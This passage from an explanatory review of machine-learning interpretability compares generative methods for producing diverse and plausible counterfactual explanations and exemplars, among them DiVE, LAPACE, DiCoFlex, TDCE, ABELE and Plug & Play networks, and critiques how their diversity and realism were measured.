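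5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the code settles, and keep the result if the uncertainty is low enough. Then start again from another random point.

With a small ball, 100 runs on a handwritten digit typically found only one class. Nearly all the results were on the surface of the ball, so its size was restricting the search. Larger balls produced more classes and lower uncertainty, but the images were less like the original. For one ambiguous digit, 100 runs produced good sevens and nines but no ones, threes or sixes, and the researchers concluded that covering every class would take more runs.

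### A determinant in latent space

∇-CLUE, from the same paper, adds determinantal diversity to the objective and moves all $k$ codes together:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i) - \lambda_D \det(K)$$

The matrix $K$ holds the similarities between the codes, and $\lambda_D$ sets the importance of diversity. With $\lambda_D = 0$, the method reduces to δ-CLUE. Random starts are still necessary, because codes that all begin at $z_0$ receive identical updates and end at the same answer.

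Ley and colleagues tested the effect of the new term by asking for ten examples and gradually raising $\lambda_D$. They used the eight most uncertain inputs from each of two datasets, handwritten digits and credit card clients. Although the search optimised only the determinant, almost every other diversity measure rose steadily, including average pairwise distance and coverage. The average uncertainty of the examples increased only slightly. ∇-CLUE also needed fewer examples than δ-CLUE to reach the same diversity.

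The agreement between the measures is reassuring because they can disagree sharply about small sets. The latent ball probably helps by preventing the search from using one extreme outlier to raise the average distance. But the test used only eight inputs per dataset, and the researchers suggest repeating it with different random starts.

The experiment also provides only limited evidence about plausibility, because it measured the classifier's uncertainty. A classifier can be certain about an unrealistic image, as the adversarial sevens in the earlier digit experiment showed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ten examples became less realistic as they spread out.

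The form of the diversity term matters too. In another test, the researchers generated examples one at a time and replaced the determinant with a simple penalty, $\lambda_D / d(z, z')$, for being close to an earlier example $z'$. With 100 examples per digit, a stronger penalty made the sets less diverse and moved the examples towards the centre of the ball. Plain δ-CLUE did better on every measure.

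### Changing different attributes of a face

For photographs, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, pursued a different kind of diversity. Their generator, DiVE, uses a VAE whose training encourages each latent coordinate to represent a separate attribute, such as hair colour or glasses. It adds a change $\varepsilon_i$ to the photograph's code for each counterfactual. The search pushes each changed image towards the desired decision, keeps the changes small and sparse, and minimises the similarity between their directions:

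$$L_{\text{div}} = \sqrt{\sum_{i \ne j} \left( \frac{\varepsilon_i^\top \varepsilon_j}{\lVert \varepsilon_i \rVert \, \lVert \varepsilon_j \rVert} \right)^2}$$

For two counterfactuals, the loss is zero if their changes are at right angles, for example if one alters only the hair and the other only the glasses, and about 1.41 if the changes point in the same direction.

The lengths of the changes cancel out of this formula, so DiVE does not favor larger changes, as it would if it rewarded distance. A drawback of the squaring is that opposite changes get the same score as identical ones. Adding a beard and removing one count as a repeat, although a developer might want to see both.

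Diverse directions can still be uninformative. If a classifier detects smiles, the easiest way to change its decision is to change the smile, and several latent coordinates may each control part of a smile. Rodríguez and colleagues call such counterfactuals *trivial*. To find non-trivial ones, they measure how strongly each latent coordinate affects the classifier, using the average squared slope of the log-probability of its output (the diagonal of the *Fisher information matrix*). They then divide the coordinates into non-overlapping groups and allow each counterfactual to change only one group. The simpler version groups coordinates with similar influence. A second version groups coordinates that affect the decision jointly, so all the parts of a smile are more likely to be in one group. Changes to different groups are at right angles, so the diversity loss is no longer needed.

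The researchers tested DiVE on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, and on Synbols, a set of synthetic symbol images. DiVE found non-trivial counterfactuals more often than earlier methods did, and it had a better Fréchet inception distance on CelebA. In one example, several altered photographs of a bald man all changed the classifier's decision. He was still bald in some of them, which exposed a fault in the classifier.

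This result partly counters the objection that plausible examples hide a model's faults. DiVE blocks the obvious change, so a realistic image can show that the classifier relies on something else. But the most influential change may be what an applicant needs to know.

### Paths to several typical cases

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, built variety into the latent space with a VAE that learns several clusters for each class. The VAE trains on the decisions of the classifier being explained, so the clusters represent the inputs that the classifier accepts or rejects. Decoding the centre of a cluster produces a typical member of that cluster.

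Their generator, LAPACE, encodes the applicant as $z_x$ and draws a straight line from there to the centre $z_c$ of each cluster in the target class:

$$z(\tau) = (1 - \tau)\, z_x + \tau\, z_c$$

As $\tau$ rises from 0 to 1, the decoded point changes from a reconstruction of the applicant into a typical approved case. LAPACE decodes a series of points along each line and runs the classifier on them to find which would be approved. With five clusters, the applicant receives five paths and can stop early on any of them for a smaller change, or continue for a more typical result. In an illustration with handwritten digits, three paths led from the same 5 to three styles of 7, one with a dash through the stem.

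Under this formula, points at the same $\tau$ on two different paths are separated in latent space by $\tau$ times the distance between the two centres. If the centres are 6 units apart, two options at $\tau = 0.3$ are 1.8 units apart. Moving further along the paths therefore tends to make the options both more typical and more different from one another, but it also requires a larger change from the applicant.

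Jiang and colleagues compared LAPACE with five other generators, using a random forest and a neural network on each of four datasets, and repeated the test on five groups of 100 inputs. LAPACE had the best local outlier factor in every case. Two of the other generators, DiCE and DRCE, also return several counterfactuals. DRCE selects varied real cases near the input. The table compares the diversity of these two generators with LAPACE's, measured by average pairwise distance. It also shows a check on the VAE, in which they trained one new classifier on real records and another on generated ones, then tested both on real records.

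| Dataset | Features | LAPACE's diversity | Accuracy after training on real records | Accuracy after training on generated records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 23 numerical | Lower | 91.8% | 90.0% |
| Wine | 11 numerical | Lower | 85.9% | 84.2% |
| Adult | 6 numerical, 7 categorical | Higher | 88.8% | 75.9% |
| COMPAS | 3 numerical, 4 categorical | Higher | 92.3% | 84.0% |

The accuracies are for the VAEs trained on the neural networks' decisions. On Adult and COMPAS, LAPACE achieved higher plausibility and diversity than the same competitors. On HELOC and wine, it traded lower diversity for higher plausibility.

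LAPACE scored highest on diversity on the two datasets that its VAE had learned least well. A loss of 13 percentage points on Adult means that the generated records miss much of how people's features relate to the classifier's decisions. Some of the extra diversity may therefore come from feature combinations that real data do not support, even though the outlier scores were good. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that VAEs have trouble with many categorical features.

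The paths also end at the same points for everyone. A small error in the application therefore cannot change where they end, which makes the advice very stable. A 25-year-old tenant and a 60-year-old homeowner would also see the same five typical borrowers. Earlier points on the paths are more personal but, by the formula, less varied.

Users can add rules, such as an upper limit on a feature, and LAPACE adjusts the latent code until the decoded point satisfies them. With five randomly chosen rules per input on HELOC and wine, it always found a valid counterfactual that satisfied them all. Overwriting the values that broke the rules on its paths also worked every time, so this test was too easy to show whether the adjustment helps.

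### Normalising flows

A VAE discards information when it compresses a record, which is one reason its reconstructions can be poor. A *normalising flow* keeps everything. It learns a reversible function $g$ that turns records into points following a bell curve with the same number of dimensions. To invent a record, it draws a point from the bell curve and applies the function in reverse. The density of any record then follows exactly from

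$$p(x' \mid x, y') = p_Z\big(g(x'; x, y')\big) \cdot \left| \det J_g(x'; x, y') \right|$$

where $p_Z$ is the bell curve's density and the last factor measures how much $g$ stretches or squeezes space around $x'$. The function also takes the applicant $x$ and the desired decision $y'$ as inputs, so the bell curve becomes a distribution of counterfactuals for that applicant.

DiCoFlex, the generator from Furman and colleagues that did well on both diversity and plausibility in its first comparison, samples counterfactuals from a flow. No collection of ideal counterfactuals exists to train it on, so the researchers use real cases instead. In each training step, the program picks a record and a target class, finds the record's $K$ nearest neighbours that the classifier puts in that class, and adjusts the flow to give them a higher density. These neighbours are a source of plausibility because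 they are real, and of diversity to the extent that they differ from one another. An applicant whose nearest approved neighbours are all alike can therefore expect suggestions that are similar to one another.

Training takes time, but generation is then almost immediate. DiCoFlex took about 0.12 seconds to produce a counterfactual for each of 100 people, whereas DiCE took over 1,000 seconds on average.

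The definition of "nearest" determines what the flow learns. DiCoFlex measures distance as

$$d_p(x, x') = \Big( \sum_{j} |x_j - x'_j|^p \Big)^{1/p}$$

and lets the user choose $p$. With $p = 2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance, so changing two features by 1 each (distance 1.41) beats changing one feature by 2. With $p = 0.01$, each changed feature contributes about 1 to the sum whatever the size of the change, so altering one feature wins.

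The researchers tested both settings. Lower outlier scores mean more plausible counterfactuals, and higher diversity scores mean more diverse ones. All scores are on logarithmic scales.

| Dataset | Outlier score, $p = 2$ | Outlier score, $p = 0.01$ | Diversity, $p = 2$ | Diversity, $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.476 | 0.453 | 13.12 | 11.37 |
| Adult | 2.156 | 1.812 | 2.04 | 0.38 |
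| Bank marketing | 0.276 | 0.247 | 3.81 | 3.01 |
| Credit card default | 0.038 | 0.034 | 62.43 | 61.59 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.861 | 0.899 | 15.67 | 15.81 |

On every dataset, the more plausible setting is also less diverse, including Give Me Some Credit, where the order of the two settings is reversed. Furman and colleagues explain that a small $p$ confines the neighbours to a small region, while $p = 2$ admits neighbours from a larger and more varied region, where the flow is more likely to sample unrealistic cases. Changing $p$ can therefore increase plausibility and reduce diversity, or the reverse, even in a generator that beats its competitors on both.

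DiCoFlex's lead over DiCE also came with less sparse changes. On the bank marketing data, DiCoFlex changed about half of the categorical features, compared with 11 per cent for DiCE.

The diversity scores also need careful interpretation because they are hypervolumes, which reflect how the counterfactuals spread over the scores for criteria such as proximity. An applicant may not notice that kind of difference. The CounterFlowNet experiments measured distances between the counterfactuals, so they are better evidence that DiCoFlex produces varied sets.

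Users can also ask DiCoFlex to leave certain features unchanged, but this only makes changes to them much less likely. On the Adult data, the share of counterfactuals that changed a person's age by more than a small margin fell from 83 to 7 per cent, and the share that changed their sex fell from 20 to 4.5 per cent. A bank would still have to filter out the counterfactuals that changed these features. Protecting capital gains and losses lowered the diversity score from 2.04 to 0.88 and improved the outlier score from 2.16 to 1.88, the same trade-off as before.

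### Diffusion for tables

A *diffusion model* trains on real records with increasing amounts of random noise and learns to remove the noise one step at a time. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) applies this process to tables of customer data. Its generator, TDCE, adds noise to the applicant's record and then removes it, adjusting the record at each step to make the desired decision more likely. The denoising keeps the altered record realistic.

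Categories make this difficult, because a loan term of either 36 or 60 months cannot move gradually from one to the other. TDCE replaces each category with a blend whose parts are

$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of category $i$, $g_i$ is random noise, and $\tau$ is a temperature. Without the noise, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would remain the same at a temperature of 1 and become about 0.99 and 0.01 at 0.3. A low temperature gives nearly pure categories but makes it hard for the classifier's nudges to have any effect, and a high one makes the model's approximations less accurate. On the Lending Club data, 0.3 worked best. At the end, TDCE picks the category with the largest share.

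If the applicant cannot change a feature, restoring its original value only at the end could produce an impossible combination. TDCE instead inserts that value at every step, with noise appropriate to the step, so the other features can adapt to it.

Zhang and colleagues tested TDCE on four datasets against six other methods. The table shows three of the methods. IM1 is Van Looveren and Klaise's autoencoder score, where lower is better.

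| Dataset | Diversity: Wachter and colleagues | Diversity: FACE | Diversity: TDCE | IM1: Wachter and colleagues | IM1: FACE | IM1: TDCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Adult | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.31 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Law school | 1.22 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.73 | 1.31 | 0.89 |

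TDCE beat FACE on both scores on all four datasets. Wachter and colleagues' method produced more diverse counterfactuals on Adult and the law school data, but only 57 and 58 per cent of them were valid, compared with 94 and 99 per cent for TDCE.

However, the paper's diversity formula compares the counterfactuals of different people. It shows whether the generator gives everyone similar counterfactuals, but not whether one applicant would receive several distinct options. It also gives higher scores to methods that change very little, because people who start out different remain different. This probably explains the high scores of Wachter and colleagues' method, which made the smallest changes on every dataset. TDCE could produce several counterfactuals for one applicant by starting with different random noise, but nothing in the procedure is designed to make them differ.

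The plausibility result is also less certain than the table suggests, because Hvilshøj and colleagues found IM1 unreliable, at least for images. But a separate check on the Lending Club data supports the result. TDCE's counterfactuals had almost exactly the same mix of 36-month and 60-month loans as real members of the target class. The other methods tended to ignore the loan term, because changing an applicant's credit score changed the decision more quickly. Matching this mix makes TDCE's counterfactuals more typical, but the loan term had little effect on the decision, so some applicants would be told to change something that barely matters.

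### How generative models fail

In a *generative adversarial network*, the generator is trained only to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. It can therefore produce the same few kinds of image over and over, whatever random numbers it receives, a failure called *mode collapse*. Each example may be plausible, but the set has little variety. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) reviewed generators for images and other complex data. It identified mode collapse and unstable training as the main weaknesses of adversarial networks, and found that few methods for such data were designed to produce diverse explanations.

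VAEs can show a milder form of the same problem. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Lending Club, C-CHVAE and REVISE, which both search a latent space, gave different applicants very similar counterfactuals. Their diversity scores were 0.19 and 0.18, about a quarter of TDCE's.

VAEs also tend to smooth away detail. If half of the training images that share a code have a black pixel (0) in one place and half have a white one (1), the output with the smallest average squared error is a grey pixel (0.5), which none of those images has there. In a bank's data, the same averaging could turn loans of 12 and 24 months into one of 18 months.

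Blurring can even improve the usual scores, so choosing a decoder by those scores alone can mean choosing the worse one. When Ley and colleagues repeated their digit experiment with VAEs that had fewer latent coordinates, the images became blurrier, but the classifier was more certain about them and the sets were more diverse.

Kirilenko and colleagues warn of another failure, in which optimising a latent code can move it outside the distribution that the VAE learned, where the decoder's output may be unrealistic. δ-CLUE restricts the search to a ball around the original code, but the ball may still contain codes unlike those the decoder was trained on.

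Straight lines can have this problem too. In the earlier example with 64 latent coordinates, typical codes lie about 8 units from the origin, but the midpoint between two unrelated codes lies only about 5.7 units away, where there are almost no training codes. The risk is smaller for LAPACE, whose latent spaces for tabular data have 5 to 18 dimensions. On HELOC and wine, the outlier scores stayed close to 1, the normal value, all along its paths.

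A generator can also learn explicitly where data are scarce. DensityFlow, from Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, trains a classifier to distinguish the real classes from an extra class of uniform random noise. If $s_k$ is the classifier's raw score for class $k$ and $s_{\text{noise}}$ its score for noise, then an ideal classifier satisfies

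$$s_k(x) - s_{\text{noise}}(x) = \log p(x \mid k) + \text{constant}$$

DensityFlow moves each input along a smooth path, keeping the change small and penalising end points where the target class has low density. The researchers checked whether seven classifiers accepted the results. On the Adult data, the average acceptance rate was 90 per cent with the density component and 82 per cent without it. But the trained path takes each input to a single end point, and the study did not measure diversity.

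Rare groups are the hardest case, because a generative model has few examples to learn from and errors on them add little to its training loss. If 2 per cent of approved applicants are self-employed, a VAE with five clusters may fit the data better by splitting the salaried applicants more finely than by giving the self-employed their own cluster. No path would then end at a typical self-employed applicant. Tan and colleagues recommend reporting results for such groups separately when the decisions have serious consequences.

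### Counterfactual texts

For a classifier of text, such as film reviews or customer complaints, a counterfactual is an edited version of the input that receives a different label. If a model classifies "The film was slow and dull" as negative and "The film was slow but moving" as positive, the second sentence is a counterfactual for the first.

The usual stand-in for plausibility is *fluency*, which is how much a text resembles human writing. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) notes that human ratings are expensive and hard to reproduce, so many researchers use a language model's *perplexity* instead:

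$$\exp\Big( -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}) \Big)$$

Here $p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$ is the probability that the language model assigns to each word given the words before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 20 equally likely words. Lower perplexity indicates more fluent text.

Perplexity is a form of density measure and has similar faults. Stock phrases score better than unusual but good sentences. Sentences with impossible content can also score well. For example, "the applicant, aged 9, retired last year" is grammatical and uses only common words.

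The standard measure of diversity is *self-BLEU*. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and self-BLEU averages it over the texts in a set, so a high score means low diversity. *Distinct-n* divides the number of different sequences of $n$ words by the total number of such sequences. For example, the counterfactuals "The film was slow but moving" and "The film was quick and funny" together contain ten two-word sequences, of which eight are different, so distinct-2 is 0.8. Two copies of either sentence would score 0.5.

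Both measures compare only wording. "The film was gripping" and "I found this movie exciting" share no words but make the same change. *CATfOOD* (2023), which generated counterfactual questions to train question-answering models, therefore measured meaning separately, partly by comparing numerical representations of the sentences, but it compared each new question with the original. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) also compared generated texts with the original, using BLEU, although it defined diversity as how much the generated texts differ from each other. Ten copies of one text could score well on such a measure if that text differed enough from the original.

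A language model's sampling temperature controls the trade-off between fluency and variety. If the two possible next words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, doubling the temperature changes these to 0.75 and 0.25. The less likely word then appears two and a half times as often, which makes the texts more varied and raises their perplexity.

Polyjuice, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, was an early general-purpose generator of counterfactual texts. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), its makers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on existing collections of counterfactuals. The user supplies a sentence and can choose a type of edit, such as negating it or deleting part of it. Polyjuice generates variants without using the classifier, and a filter then selects the ones that change the prediction most. Study participants could not predict how a model would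 respond to these texts, which suggests that the texts can reveal unexpected behaviour.

Polyjuice has limited use because it depends on example counterfactuals, and *TIGTEC* (2023) points out that many classification tasks have none to learn from. Its output could also be obviously implausible. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) found that some of its texts still contained the placeholder words that mark gaps, and the researchers had to delete these before asking people to rate the texts.

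Larger language models can write more varied counterfactuals from instructions alone. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate up to ten questions that test whether an explanation helps people predict a model's other answers. On questions that require general knowledge, a mixture of texts from the two models scored 72.9 for diversity of wording, compared with 43.6 for Polyjuice. On a diversity measure based on cosine similarity, the scores were 29.6 and 15.1. Each model alone also scored higher than Polyjuice, but lower than the mixture.

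In *DISCO* (2022), GPT-3's counterfactuals had much lower self-BLEU than human-written ones. As a group, they were also further from the original texts, which the researchers took as a sign that they contained more varied information. Distance alone doesn't show this, because strange or irrelevant texts would also be far from the originals.

These experiments used models that are now several generations old. Current models rarely write clumsy sentences, so fluency has become a weak test of plausibility. For example, an application can be fluent even if it describes a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

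## Generated exemplars for image models

An exemplar illustrates a decision instead of reversing it, which changes the balance between diversity and plausibility. A counterfactual should stay close to the original, so it often ends up near the decision boundary, where real inputs may be scarce. An exemplar can lie anywhere the model gives the same answer, including the densest part of the class, so plausibility is easier to achieve. But plausibility alone is less useful for exemplars, because even a copy of the original image is plausible, and the user learns nothing from it.

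A useful set of exemplars shows the range of inputs that the model puts in the same class, such as how untidy a handwritten nine can be and still be classified as a nine. Unusual members of a class are the most informative about that range, but they are also the most likely to fail a plausibility test.

### How ABELE works

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) introduced the generator ABELE in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*. It explains one image at a time and needs only the classifier's outputs. Alongside exemplars, it returns *counter-exemplars*, which are generated images that resemble the original but that the classifier assigns to another class.

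ABELE relies on an *adversarial autoencoder*, which has a discriminator attached to its latent space. The discriminator learns to distinguish the codes of real images from random draws from a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. As with a VAE, random draws should then decode to realistic images. The procedure has six steps:

1. Encode the image as a short code $z$. Guidotti and colleagues used 4 numbers for handwritten digits, 8 for pictures of clothing and 16 for small colour photographs.
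2. Use a genetic algorithm to create a neighbourhood of codes similar to $z$, some for the same class and some for others.
3. Reject codes that the discriminator scores below 0.5, decode the rest, and run the classifier on the resulting images.
4. Fit a decision tree that predicts the classifier's labels from the codes.
5. Read from the tree the rule that $z$ satisfies, and the rules for other classes that $z$ comes closest to satisfying.
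6. Draw random codes, keep those that satisfy one of these rules and pass the discriminator, and decode them. The rule for $z$ gives exemplars and the other rules give counter-exemplars.

Most of the variety comes from the last step, because a rule usually restricts only a few coordinates. In a later version for skin lesions, the rule for one mole restricted only six of 256 coordinates. This diversity is incidental, because nothing in the procedure is designed to make the exemplars differ from one another.

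The discriminator then removes some of this variety. A higher threshold admits only the more reliable codes but slows generation. Guidotti and colleagues did not measure the threshold's effect on diversity, but a strict one would probably exclude codes far from the centre of the bell curve first, along with some unusual but genuine kinds of image.

The discriminator is also an imperfect test of realism. It scores only the code, so it cannot detect errors that the decoder introduces into the image. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator cannot distinguish real codes from random draws and scores both at about 0.5, which is the threshold.

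Another weakness is that the last step relies on the tree's rule instead of running the classifier again, so a supposed exemplar may belong to another class where the tree is wrong. Guidotti and colleagues compared the tree with the simple model that LIME fits around an input. For random forests, the tree matched the classifier's decisions better on all three datasets. For neural networks, LIME's model matched them slightly better, though its accuracy varied more from image to image.

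The exemplars showed some of the range of images that a network would put in one class. One network labelled a digit as a nine even when it looked very much like a four, as long as the top of the loop was closed. It labelled a counter-exemplar with a gap in the loop as a four.

### Exemplars of skin lesions

Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) adapted ABELE to medical images in *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*. Their classifier sorts photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses, including harmless moles and melanoma. Averaged over the diagnoses, it recognised 84 per cent of cases in the researchers' own validation images but 49 per cent in the official test set, possibly because that set included conditions missing from the training data.

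An ordinary adversarial autoencoder performed very poorly on these images, mostly because of persistent mode collapse. Metta and colleagues suspect that the causes include the small number of images, their high resolution and the rarity of malignant lesions. They made three changes:

- They trained the autoencoder on images 7 pixels wide, then added layers and doubled the width until it reached 224 pixels. The network could learn large structures before fine detail.
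- They added noise to the training images and made the autoencoder recover the clean versions, which stops it from simply copying its input.
- They let the discriminator compare all the members of a training batch, so that it could reject batches whose members were too similar.

The last change, called *minibatch discrimination*, rewards variety directly, which ABELE's own sampling step does not. Metta and colleagues report much less mode collapse but give no diversity score. The reconstruction error ranged from 0.08 for the most common type of lesion to 0.24 for the rarest. Exemplars of rare lesions, which a doctor may need most, are therefore likely to be the least accurate.

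Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2023) tested the system on 156 people in *Improving trust and confidence in medical skin lesion diagnosis*. In each of ten cases, participants saw an unlabelled lesion with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars and chose between two diagnoses. People who specialised in medicine or dermatology were right 91 per cent of the time, and the others 79 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the images probably helped the non-specialists. The study had no comparison group without exemplars, so the specialists might have done as well from their own knowledge alone.

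Participants also rated their confidence in the classifier's diagnosis before and after seeing the explanation. On average, it rose from 68 to 77 out of 100. The largest rise, about 22 points, came in the sixth case, where the researchers had deliberately included a wrong diagnosis and misleading exemplars. Even the medical experts' confidence in that diagnosis rose from 39 to 62, so realistic exemplars can evidently make people trust a mistake.

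The experts became more cautious afterwards. Their average confidence fell from 78 in the first five cases to 64 in the last four, though differences between the cases could explain part of the drop. Both experts and non-experts found exemplars more helpful than counter-exemplars.

### Images that excite one unit

Developers also use exemplars to study a single *unit* of a network, such as one neuron or a group of neurons that detect the same pattern. The unit's output is its *activation*, and an exemplar is an image that makes the activation high. Developers can create such an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the activation. Without further constraints, the result is mostly fine-grained noise, closely related to adversarial examples.

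*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) orders the methods for making generated images more realistic by how strongly they constrain the image. The weakest penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or require the image to keep activating the unit after small shifts and rotations. A stronger method uses a generative model trained on real images. The strongest searches a dataset instead of generating an image. Stronger constraints give more realistic images, but a learned model makes it unclear which details come from the network under examination and which from the model. Altmeyer and colleagues later raised much the same objection to plausible counterfactuals.

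A single generated image can mislead even when it is realistic. For one unit, the search produced the top of a dog's head with two eyes, which suggests that the unit detects dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues therefore optimised several images together and added a diversity term:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{u,v} a_i(u,v)\, a_j(u,v), \qquad C = -\sum_{a} \sum_{b \ne a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a) \cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a) \rVert \, \lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b) \rVert}$$

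Here $a_i(u,v)$ is the response of pattern detector $i$ at position $(u,v)$, so the matrix $G$ records which patterns occur together in an image. The term $C$ is highest when the matrices of different images have little in common. Because $G$ sums over all positions, moving the same dog to another corner raises $C$ very little, whereas a new texture raises it a lot.

With this term, some of the images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur texture. Real images supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Images generated for another unit showed cats, foxes and cars, a mixture that might not have been visible in a single image.

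Rewarding diversity could also add unrelated details to the images, such as stray eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, a developer might want footballs, golf balls and tennis balls in separate images, but the method did not divide them that clearly.

### A prior that adds variety

Generative models can make exemplar images realistic, but an early method produced images that were too similar. The method searched a generator's latent space for codes whose images strongly activated a classifier's output for a chosen class. For the cardoon, a thistle-like plant, almost every image was a close-up of a single plant against a green background, even when the search began from different random points. The images resembled the nine training photographs that activated the cardoon output most, and varied much less than ordinary cardoon photographs.

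Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) tried to improve both quality and variety in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*. Their general update rule is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \epsilon_1 \nabla_x \log p(x) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) + \epsilon_3\, \eta$$

Here $x$ is the current image, and $\nabla_x$ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards images in general, the $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards the chosen class $c$, and the last term adds random noise $\eta$ so the search keeps exploring. The best version applies the rule to latent codes instead of pixels. It estimates the $\epsilon_1$ term by passing the code through an autoencoder and measuring how the reconstruction differs from the code, since the reconstruction tends to be more typical.

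Nguyen and colleagues found that the variety came from the learned prior, the $\epsilon_1$ term, and that the best version used almost no noise ($\epsilon_3 = 10^{-17}$). With a small weight on the prior, the search moved from one planetarium to another, whereas without the prior it stayed on nearly the same picture. A large weight overwhelmed the class and produced generic images. Rewarding plausibility therefore increased diversity up to a point.

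The table compares the results with real photographs and with AC-GAN, an earlier adversarial network. Recognition is the share of images that a separate classifier assigns to the intended class. The last column shows how many of the 1,000 classes have more varied images than the least varied class of real photographs.

| Images | Width (pixels) | Recognition | Similarity within a class (lower is more varied) | Sufficiently varied classes |
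|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 | 76.1% | 0.10 | 999 |
| Plug and Play | 256 | 59.6% | 0.23 | 829 |
| Plug and Play, reduced | 128 | 54.8% | 0.25 | 770 |
| AC-GAN | 128 | 10.1% | – | 847 |

At the same size, the new images were over five times as likely as AC-GAN's to be recognisable, but fewer of their classes were sufficiently varied. Real photographs were better than both on every measure.

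The same method can show what activates a unit inside the network. For a unit that earlier researchers had identified as a face detector, the method generated human faces, dogs' faces and houses with windows like eye sockets. The houses are useful to a developer because they suggest where the network might make mistakes.

### Are real images better?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much people learn from generated images in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images that strongly excited a unit and others that excited it very little. These were either real photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would excite the unit strongly.

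In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with real ones. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. They were also more confident with real images and answered almost four seconds faster.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of reference images.

| Reference images | Synthetic | Real |
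|---|---|---|
| One that excites the unit | 64% | 73% |
| Nine that excite it and nine that do not | 72% | 91% |

Extra images helped in both conditions, but real ones helped more. The experiment varied the number of images, not their diversity, so the gain is only indirect evidence that diversity helps. Experts in neural networks did no better than lay people, and units that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations gave much the same results as random ones.

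The test somewhat favoured real images because the new photographs were also real. Borowski and colleagues reply that developers mostly want to know how a network behaves on real inputs, which is fair for that purpose. But they chose photographs from the extremes of each unit's activation and tested only one visualisation method, so the gap may differ in size with harder choices or newer generators.

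### Prototypes and criticisms

If real images work this well, a developer could select exemplars instead of generating them. The images that excite a unit most may all be alike, however, so the selection needs a rule for variety. MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo introduced in 2016, selects *prototypes* that together represent a dataset and *criticisms* that the prototypes represent badly. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which for $n$ images $x_i$ and $m$ prototypes $z_j$ is

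$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, z_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j)$$

where $k$ measures similarity. A good set of prototypes makes this quantity small. The middle term favours prototypes that resemble many images, and the last term penalises prototypes that resemble one another, so one formula covers both typicality and diversity.

Small groups can still be left without a prototype. Suppose 90 per cent of a class's images show dogs' faces and 10 per cent show whole dogs, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them. Two face prototypes give a score of 0.02, while one of each gives a worse score of 0.32. Including a whole dog improves the score only when there are at least six prototypes. With fewer, whole dogs can appear only as criticisms, which is a good reason to show criticisms alongside prototypes.

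Every image is real and therefore plausible, but Guidotti and colleagues object that the selection does not depend on the classifier. A developer could partly fix this by selecting only from images that the classifier assigns to one class.

Guidotti and colleagues also compared the two approaches without human participants. They had a simple program classify each new image by the nearest of a few labelled examples. ABELE's exemplars and counter-exemplars gave higher accuracy than MMD-critic's selection with one to four examples, but lower accuracy with more. The test measures how well the examples represent the true classes, which is not quite the same as explaining the classifier.

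### Diffusion models for exemplars

Newer generators use diffusion models to keep the images realistic. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a search for a text prompt that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion produce images that activate chosen neurons or classes. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that prompts are too limited, because many of the patterns inside a network are hard to put into words.

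Their own generator, EnergyDPS, does without prompts. It samples from

$$q_\beta(x) \propto p(x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, s(x)\big)$$

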